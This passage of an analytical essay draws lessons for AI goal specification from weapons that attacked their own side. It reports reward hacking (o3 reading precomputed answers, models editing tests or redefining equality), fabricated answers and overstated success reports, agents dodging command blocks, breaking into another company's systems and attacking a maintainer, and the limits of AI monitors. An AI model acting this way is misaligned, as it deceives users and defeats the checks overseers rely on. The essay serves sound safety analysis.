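With Patriot's rate of one in 20,500 and 41,000 sorties, the chance of at least one accident is about 86 per cent. The formula doesn't depend on complexity, so even simple torpedoes will eventually circle back if navies fire enough of them. Perrow's theory applies only to accidents that surprised everyone, and many of these did not. The type of pin that sheared at Lohatla had already failed in another country. Tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, and *Gettysburg*'s log had recorded IFF failures for days. Hindsight inflates this list somewhat, because investigators look for warnings only after an accident and miss those that came to nothing.

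Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because he considers only one remedy, redundancy (adding backups). Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Two of the oldest precautions against self-targeting, diving a U-boat after it fires and closing an airspace to friendly aircraft, do this by keeping friendly craft out of the weapon's reach without adding a device that can fail.

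### High-reliability organisations

A rival school of researchers has studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and fire crews. They credit shared priorities, constant learning, backups, and a willingness to let experienced low-ranking people make urgent decisions. If they are right, the same weapon should be much safer with a practised, candid crew.

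The *Gettysburg* case fits well. The cruiser had barely trained with its group, nobody reported the failing IFF up the chain of command, and the person who recognised the jet did not insist. The *Tang* case fits badly, because the crew had inspected the torpedo an hour before it sank the submarine.

Dulac and colleagues object that the carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a ship can delay or divert its aircraft and far fewer goals compete with safety than in war. Leveson adds in her book that even the most junior sailor on a carrier can call off a landing, which works because going round again is nearly always safe. Air defence has no equally safe option, because a sailor who calls "hold fire" may save a friendly jet or let a missile reach the ship.

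### Requirements and procurement

Leveson thinks modern accidents often happen while every part is working. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a brief, normal signal as they unfolded. The software, working as specified, treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, more reliable parts will not help much.

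The nine specification errors and Patriot's broad criteria fit her claim. The table doesn't support "virtually all", though, because a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. Several weapons in the table had no software, so her claim doesn't cover them. Her evidence is also her own reading of hundreds of accident reports, so it is open to Johnson and Holloway's point about classification.

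Ding traces the problem further back, to how armed forces buy software. Contractors typically write down the requirements, build the system and let the users try it near the end, when changes are expensive. He predicts that accidents will come from confusing screens and known faults. His model case is the failure to stop the Scud at Dhahran in 1991. Specialists knew of the clock error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

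The *Gettysburg* incident is a useful test of Ding's theory because it happened about two months after his article came out. The known but unrepaired IFF faults are what he predicts, although the crew's silence about them fits the high-reliability school equally well. His theory explains less about jammed rudders. His positive example is also weak evidence. A team of Air Force programmers repaired flight-planning software within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, but that was one 17-day operation, and the software did not control weapons.

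In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for the research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) similarly argues that the main danger lies in how forces develop, test and use these systems, and that the popular fears about autonomy are a smaller risk.

Each of these theories explains part of the Tornado case, so the case can't show which is right. Three safeguards failed together, the crew had little experience, the criterion was too broad, and earlier tests had shown the problem. The clearest way to distinguish the theories is by whether anyone knew of the fault in advance, and in the best-documented cases someone usually did. That favours Ding and the high-reliability school over the strong form of Perrow's theory.

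### The cases nobody recorded

Most of the evidence about why submarines sank was lost with them. Naval History and Heritage Command counts 52 American submarines lost in the war, or 44 without strandings and accidents. The command lists survivors from only eight of the 44, and two of those eight, *Tang* and *Tullibee*, had sunk themselves. War History Online's *US WW2 Sub Sunk Itself* reports that people blamed the enemy for *Tullibee*'s loss until her one survivor came home.

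If the same proportion held for the other 36 boats, nine more would have sunk themselves. That is almost certainly too high, because both submarines had men on the bridge, whom an explosion can throw into the sea alive, while depth charges that destroy a boat far below the surface leave no survivors. The true number could be zero or several.

Near misses are missing from the records for a different reason. The Bureau of Ships' *Briefs of War Damage Incurred by U.S. Submarine During World War II* lists 110 cases in which submarines survived an attack by either side, but it includes a case only if the damage was "more than negligible" or the case was interesting. A torpedo that circled and missed would normally not be listed. The table contains no harmless circular runs, although there were at least 28 if Amusing Planet's figure is right.

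Secrecy and fame distort the rest of the cases. Governments have withheld details of the Patriot and *Konarak* accidents, while popular accounts keep repeating the doubtful story of the Sergeant York and the latrine fan. Americans operated the weapon in at least 17 of the 29 cases. This probably reflects how often the United States fights and how much it publishes, so it is weak evidence that American crews are unusually careless.

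The table's main limitation is that it doesn't count the times these weapons worked. Nobody knows how many T5s passed near a U-boat or how often a Phalanx correctly held fire, so the table can't give a failure rate for any weapon or show that one cause is more common than another. Even for Patriot, the best-counted system, the rate depends on which incidents are included. Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is 18 per cent, but Ding gets 25 per cent, or three in 12, by including the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery was the victim.

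A fair comparison would also need to include how often people make the same mistake without automated target selection. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines one such case, in which the pilots of two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994.

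## Lessons for specifying the goals of AI systems

The US Navy learned what a T5 torpedo would attack by opening two of them and tracing the circuits. Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training, rather than writing a target criterion, and then have to infer from its behaviour what goal it has learned. Cases of weapons attacking their own side are still useful to these developers, who also have to express a purpose through something measurable, but some of the lessons apply much better than others.

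### Reward, examples and written instructions

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour with examples, rewards and written instructions.

The most direct way to specify a goal is with examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers and train the model to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can come from people who compare answers. It can also come from a program that checks an outcome, such as whether code passes its tests, so people don't have to judge the attempts (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*). Developers and users also tell the model what they want in plain language. These instructions affect that conversation but don't change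 the model's weights.

Let $R$ be the reward that developers would give if they could judge all behaviour perfectly, and $\hat R$ the reward they actually compute. Training raises the average of $\hat R$, so $\hat R$ plays roughly the role that the set $C$ played in a weapon. For a coding model, passing the tests stands in for working code, much as propeller noise stood in for an escort ship. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding tasks, cites a 2022 proof that almost every stand-in of this kind is hackable, meaning that some change in behaviour raises $\hat R$ and lowers $R$. The proof does not show that a particular model will find such a change.

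OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one small error that involved all three methods. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, answers with those words tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. Some of the model's answers became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. When employees found the habit in a new model, they added a written instruction to suppress it.

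### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a system scores highly on $\hat R$ by doing something its developers or users did not want. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known collection of examples in 2020. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute overview, describes several of them. In one, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race. In another, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of the ball instead, which looked like a grasp to the human judge.

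Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the reward $R$ is right. The system learns a goal $R'$ that agrees with $R$ in training, and competently keeps pursuing $R'$ in new conditions where the two differ. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal, since otherwise it has merely failed at the task.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. In another game, the agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between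 a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.

Developers can tell the two failures apart by checking how the bad behaviour scores under their own rule. They need to fix the rule for the circling boat, because circling scores well. The agent that runs past the coin scores zero, so its rule is fine and the training needs more variety. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result.

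The goblins came partly from a fault in the rule, since the reward favoured them under the Nerdy personality. But they also became more common, by nearly the same proportion, in answers where that reward had never applied.

None of the weapons in the table learned its criterion, so none could misgeneralise in this sense. The T5's designers, for instance, did not train it on examples of escorts.

DeepMind's researchers had already split the problem in a similar way. Their 2017 AI Safety Gridworlds are small games played on a grid. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, explain that in the "specification" games the visible reward differs from what the designers want, while in the "robustness" games the two match but conditions change. In 2018 DeepMind's safety team added "assurance", the monitoring and control of a system in use. Specification errors, sensor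 errors and supervision lapses fit these three categories fairly well. CoinRun fits less neatly, because it counts as a robustness problem but ends with a system pursuing the wrong goal.

### The drone story of 2023

The most famous case of an AI weapon attacking its own side is fictional. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points by destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes told it to hold back. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," he said (The Irish Times, *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test*, 2023). In the rest of the story, according to PolitiFact, trainers taught the drone not to kill the operator, and it then destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

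The conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published a correction on 2 June. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated", according to the statement in The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test*.

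As a thought experiment, the story is a fair illustration of specification gaming and is similar to Wiener's war-game machine. But it depends on a rather odd scoring rule that gave the drone points for strikes the operator had forbidden. If only approved strikes had counted, killing the operator would have stopped the drone from earning any more points. The story is not evidence of how often real systems behave like this, and nobody should cite it as a test result.

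### Cheating on tests in 2025 and 2026

There is now plenty of real evidence, most of it from programming. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes how OpenAI's model o3 handled automatically scored tasks. When METR asked for a fast program, o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already worked out, and disabled part of the timing. METR later asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

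METR then varied the wording of one task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

These differences don't mean much, because with 20 runs the gap between 70 and 80 per cent is only two runs. The important result is that the rate is high in every row. People paid to do METR's tasks also had a reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one comparable case among them.

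*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating more cleanly, by altering the tests for programming problems so that they contradict the written description. For example, a description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A program that follows the description must fail, so any pass shows that the model cheated. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of impossible tasks based on large software projects, but 2.9 per cent of the equivalent set of short, self-contained problems.

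Training seems to be part of the cause of specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings, most of which did not involve code. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The comparison is slightly biased against the later models, because some of the earlier ones could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat.

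Anthropic's November 2025 study examined what else changes when a model learns to cheat in training. According to Rogero's summary, other misbehaviour also became much more common, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this misbehaviour from casual chat but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the tests worked better. A model that then exploits them is following its instructions, so training does not reward disobedience. Rogero notes that this method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

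These models are old now, but newer ones still behave this way. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's main set of software tasks than any public model it had tested on them. It is unclear whether more capable models generally cheat more, because *SpecBench* found that they cheated less.

### State what must not be harmed

*El Paso*'s automatic gun had a rule for what to shoot at but none for what lay behind the target, and its shells hit *Iwo Jima*. Requests to AI agents often have a similar omission, giving a goal without saying what to avoid harming. Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a user who asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. When the user asked it to move them up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled a stranger's reservation. The user had not mentioned other members, presumably because a human assistant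 would not need to be told to leave their reservations alone.

Other omissions have been more serious. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on the volunteer maintainer of a software library who had rejected its code. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to a security test.

Spelling out the harm helps. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular exploit, gaming became less common in every model except one, whose rate was already low. In a simulated sales job, it fell almost to zero.

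But a written prohibition does not restrain a language model the way a mechanical stop restrains a gun. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software, and found 16,118 episodes in which a user visibly objected to what the agent had done. In 38 per cent of those episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. In only 10 per cent had it gone beyond the request, which is the fault that better constraints should prevent. The study did not count the constraints that agents obeyed, and users are quick to complain about a broken rule, so the 38 per cent is not the rate at which agents ignore constraints, but it does show that stating a rule is often not enough.

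Developers could put the prohibition into the reward instead, by training on

$$\hat R - \lambda \hat H,$$

where $\hat H$ is a measure of harm and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. This should be more dependable than a sentence in a prompt. But $\hat H$ is itself a stand-in. A measure that counts deleted files will not register a cancelled gym booking, and a model under pressure to score well may find the difference. The lesson therefore holds for AI, but stating the harm is where the work starts.

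### Test at the base rates of real use

In 2003 Patriot met so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft that even rare mistakes made up a large share of its engagements. The general point is that a failure rate belongs to a system and a set of conditions together. If a share $w_i$ of real use consists of tasks of type $i$, on which the system fails at a rate $q_i$, its overall failure rate is

$$q = \sum_i w_i q_i.$$

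METR's results for o3 show how much the overall cheating rate depends on the weight given to each kind of task. The model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large collection of tasks, but in every run of one task from another collection. METR suspected that the difference arose because the second collection let the model see the whole scoring program, or because its tasks were harder. If tasks like the one it always cheated on made up 1 per cent of real use, and the rest resembled the first collection, o3 would cheat in about 1.7 per cent of runs. If they made up 20 per cent, it would cheat in about 21 per cent. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing what people use the model for.

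Records of real use supply some of the missing information. Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined 8,600 coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). In 1.8 per cent of the public ones, the agent seriously overstated its success, which would amount to many sessions if millions of people used the tool. Tang and colleagues found that in more than 90 per cent of the episodes in their data, the only harm was lost effort and trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Both studies use sessions that people agreed to publish or a company's own traffic, so neither is a representative sample of all use.

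Testing a system only on cases as they naturally occur is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a system fails once in 20,500 uses, as Patriot did per sortie, developers need about 61,000 realistic tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. They also need tests that deliberately overrepresent the dangerous cases.

Natural rates can also be wrong for training. If the coin in CoinRun were misplaced in one of every 10,000 levels of real play, an agent trained on levels at that rate would hardly ever see a misplaced coin. Langosco and colleagues got their improvement by misplacing the coin in 2 per cent of training levels, which would be 200 times the natural rate. So a system should be trained on a different mix of cases from the one used to estimate how often it fails.

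### Expect exclusion rules to cover only foreseen cases

The designers of the Mark 24 torpedo gave it a depth ceiling to protect friendly ships on the surface, but the ceiling did not protect a friendly submarine that had dived.

*ImpossibleBench* contains a close equivalent. Its loosest prompts included an instruction, in capital letters, not to modify the tests. Under those prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time on the short problems with openly contradictory tests. Many cheats technically obeyed the instruction. A model might write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or redefine "equals" so that every comparison came out true. On the larger projects, OpenAI's models used a wide range of such methods, and a longer list of exclusions might have stopped them. It would have made little difference to the Claude models and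 Qwen3-Coder, which mostly just edited the tests despite the instruction not to.

A broader instruction worked much better on the short problems. It told models to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape the code around the tests. GPT-5's cheating fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, and o3's to 33 per cent. This counts against the lesson as stated, because it suggests that a rule expressing the purpose can cover cases nobody has listed, although a torpedo could never have used such a rule.

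The effect was weaker on the large projects, which were more realistic. GPT-5 cheated on them 66 per cent of the time with a loose prompt and 54 per cent with a strict one. METR's request to use only the methods the designer intended was about as broad as a rule can be, and it had no visible benefit.

Researchers wrote even the best of these prompts with the exploit in mind, an advantage ordinary users lack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge this about their own instructions and expect smaller effects in real use. Zhu offers a sensible alternative, which is for someone to review the agent's plan before it acts. It is hard to predict that an agent will cancel a stranger's booking, but easy to see the problem when it appears in the plan. The review works only if there is time for it and the plan describes what the agent will really do.

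### Make defaults safe

At Kandahar, a satellite receiver apparently filled a gap with a value that looked valid, its own position.

Language models do this too. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, a model had to complete several tasks, one of which was to summarise an article, but the file describing that task was empty. The scoring program, which the model could read, only checked that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read it and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 per cent.

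Zhong and colleagues tried something similar on the large projects by letting models stop and flag a problem for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Offering this option can therefore be one of the most effective easy measures, but only with a model that uses it.

An exit of this kind is only an option, while the receiver's screen appeared whatever the controller did. An AI agent's permissions are a closer equivalent to that screen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, the models almost stopped cheating but also did worse on honest tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their honest performance and made editing the tests impossible, though the other tricks still worked. A permission that the computer enforces deserves more trust than an instruction because it does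 not depend on the model's cooperation.

Safe defaults also annoy people. Some of the broken constraints in Tang and colleagues' data were requests that the agent stop asking for confirmation. A user who has approved fifty harmless steps will want to turn confirmation off, but the fifty-first step may do harm. The captain of USS *Stark* faced a far more dangerous version of this choice when he kept his gun in manual mode. It seems best to require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or publishing something.

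### Give supervisors independent evidence

*Gettysburg*'s captain needed a source that did not depend on the cruiser's faulty equipment, such as a voice call to the carrier.

The supervisor of an AI agent often has only the agent's own report. That report was wrong in 23 per cent of Tang and colleagues' episodes, typically because the agent said that something worked when it did not. Transluce describes a clear case in which a planning agent was meant to interview its user, but the tool for asking questions was broken and all sixteen questions came back with empty replies. The agent recorded an answer to each and saved a document listing a dozen decisions. This was the same mistake as treating a transponder's silence as a hostile answer. The user, confused at never having been asked anything, caught the mistake because they had evidence from outside the agent's report.

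Developers increasingly use a second AI model as a monitor. In *ImpossibleBench*, such monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on large projects. Even at the higher detection rate, most alarms can be false when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 sessions in 1,000 contain cheating, and the monitor catches 87 per cent of them but also wrongly flags an invented 5 per cent of the honest sessions. It raises about 17 true alarms and 49 false ones, so roughly one alarm in four is real. A person has to check these alarms and may learn to ignore them.

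Using two methods is better than one. METR checked an older model's runs with an AI monitor and by inspecting unusually high scores. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the monitor found two more, and the inspection found one more. If the methods were independent, we could estimate the total as

$$\frac{4 \times 3}{2} = 6,$$

which would mean that only one case escaped both. But blatant cheating is probably easier for both methods to catch, so the real number may well be higher. Numbers this small can't settle it.

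Keeping a monitor independent of the model it checks is hard. Two models that learned from similar data may share a blind spot, as *Gettysburg*'s identification systems apparently shared a faulty program. Developers can also destroy that independence by training a model to satisfy its monitor, which makes the monitor's approval much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring, then fixing them. Zhu and his colleagues want to combine AI monitors with software rules, security controls and human approval for critical steps.

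This lesson applies to AI systems better than the other four do, at least while people can check the work. If nobody can tell a brilliant solution from a convincing fake, there may be no independent evidence to give.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A T5 torpedo's hydrophones could not distinguish a U-boat from an escort. The o3 model could distinguish cheating from what the user wanted, since its output after it cheated described the cheating as not what the user wanted. METR contrasts this with the game-playing boat, which had no concept of a race. With modern models, then, the difficulty is often getting them to act on a distinction they can already draw. Better sensors and sharper descriptions, the natural remedies for weapons, help much less with that problem.

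Another difference is that the older systems are easier to inspect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that systems such as Patriot and Aegis follow explicit rules, so engineers can trace a bad decision afterwards. With a trained model, they have to experiment. Langosco and colleagues needed extra tests to establish that their agent was moving right and not heading for the wall at the end of the level. But inspectability may have helped less in practice than this suggests. Anyone could look up the "AAA" label on the B-52's radar, but the crew that fired at it probably didn't know about it.

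A torpedo also does not look for new ways to succeed. Once the German navy knew that a T5 kept a constant depth, a U-boat could dive beneath it, and the next T5 would not have learned to follow. By contrast, according to Rogero, when Qwen's developers blocked some commands that let their agents find answers online in early 2026, the agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Such adaptation undermines any safeguard that relies on the system staying the same.

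A torpedo also doesn't respond to the people supervising it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people in order to finish, or to appear to have finished, though METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power. The finding has no counterpart in the history of weapons. *Gettysburg*'s identification system misled its captain, but it did so because it was broken.

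Finally, the crew of a ship that hits itself usually find out, though this is less true of submarines, as the loss of *Tullibee* shows. Errors in training an AI system can be harder to notice. The goblins became noticeable in November 2025, when OpenAI measured a 175 per cent rise in the word "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company found the cause only months later, after it had begun training GPT-5.5. Goblins are harmless, but a slight bias in medical or financial advice could spread in the same way and be much harder to spot.

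### What simple machines can still teach

One could reply that these weapons are useful examples because they are simple. A T5 had no bad intentions, hidden reasoning or flawed training that could explain an attack on its own side, so if its parts worked, the only remaining explanation is the specification. A simple case can therefore show that a wrong objective is enough to cause harm. This is hard to show with a language model, because its behavior has many possible explanations.

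DeepMind's gridworlds rest on the same idea. Çağatan and Zhao gave these old games to modern language models as text, and their results give the idea some support. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single scoring square and did not complete the course, nearly the same behaviour as in Krakovna's collection. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the visible score rose but the hidden measure of what the designers wanted did not.

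Their results also show that a simple setting can mislead. The models received the grid and a list of moves but no statement of the goal, so some apparent gaming may have been confusion. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, although another model reached 48 without being told. In a different game, the designers wanted agents not to resist being switched off, and one model scored almost perfectly because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

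The opposing view is that torpedoes and gridworlds make the problem look easier than it is. They leave out the search for loopholes, the spread of bad behavior from one task to another, and the possibility that a system acts differently when someone is checking. An engineer who had studied only torpedoes might conclude that one good exclusion rule and a long enough straight run would be enough.

Both views can be right, because they concern different questions. Simple machines are good evidence that a system can work as designed and still attack the people it serves. They are weak evidence about how often a capable AI system will do something comparable, and weaker still about which remedy will last. The 20,574 coding sessions are better evidence on both of those questions than all the torpedo cases in the table, even though almost all of the harm in those sessions was wasted time.
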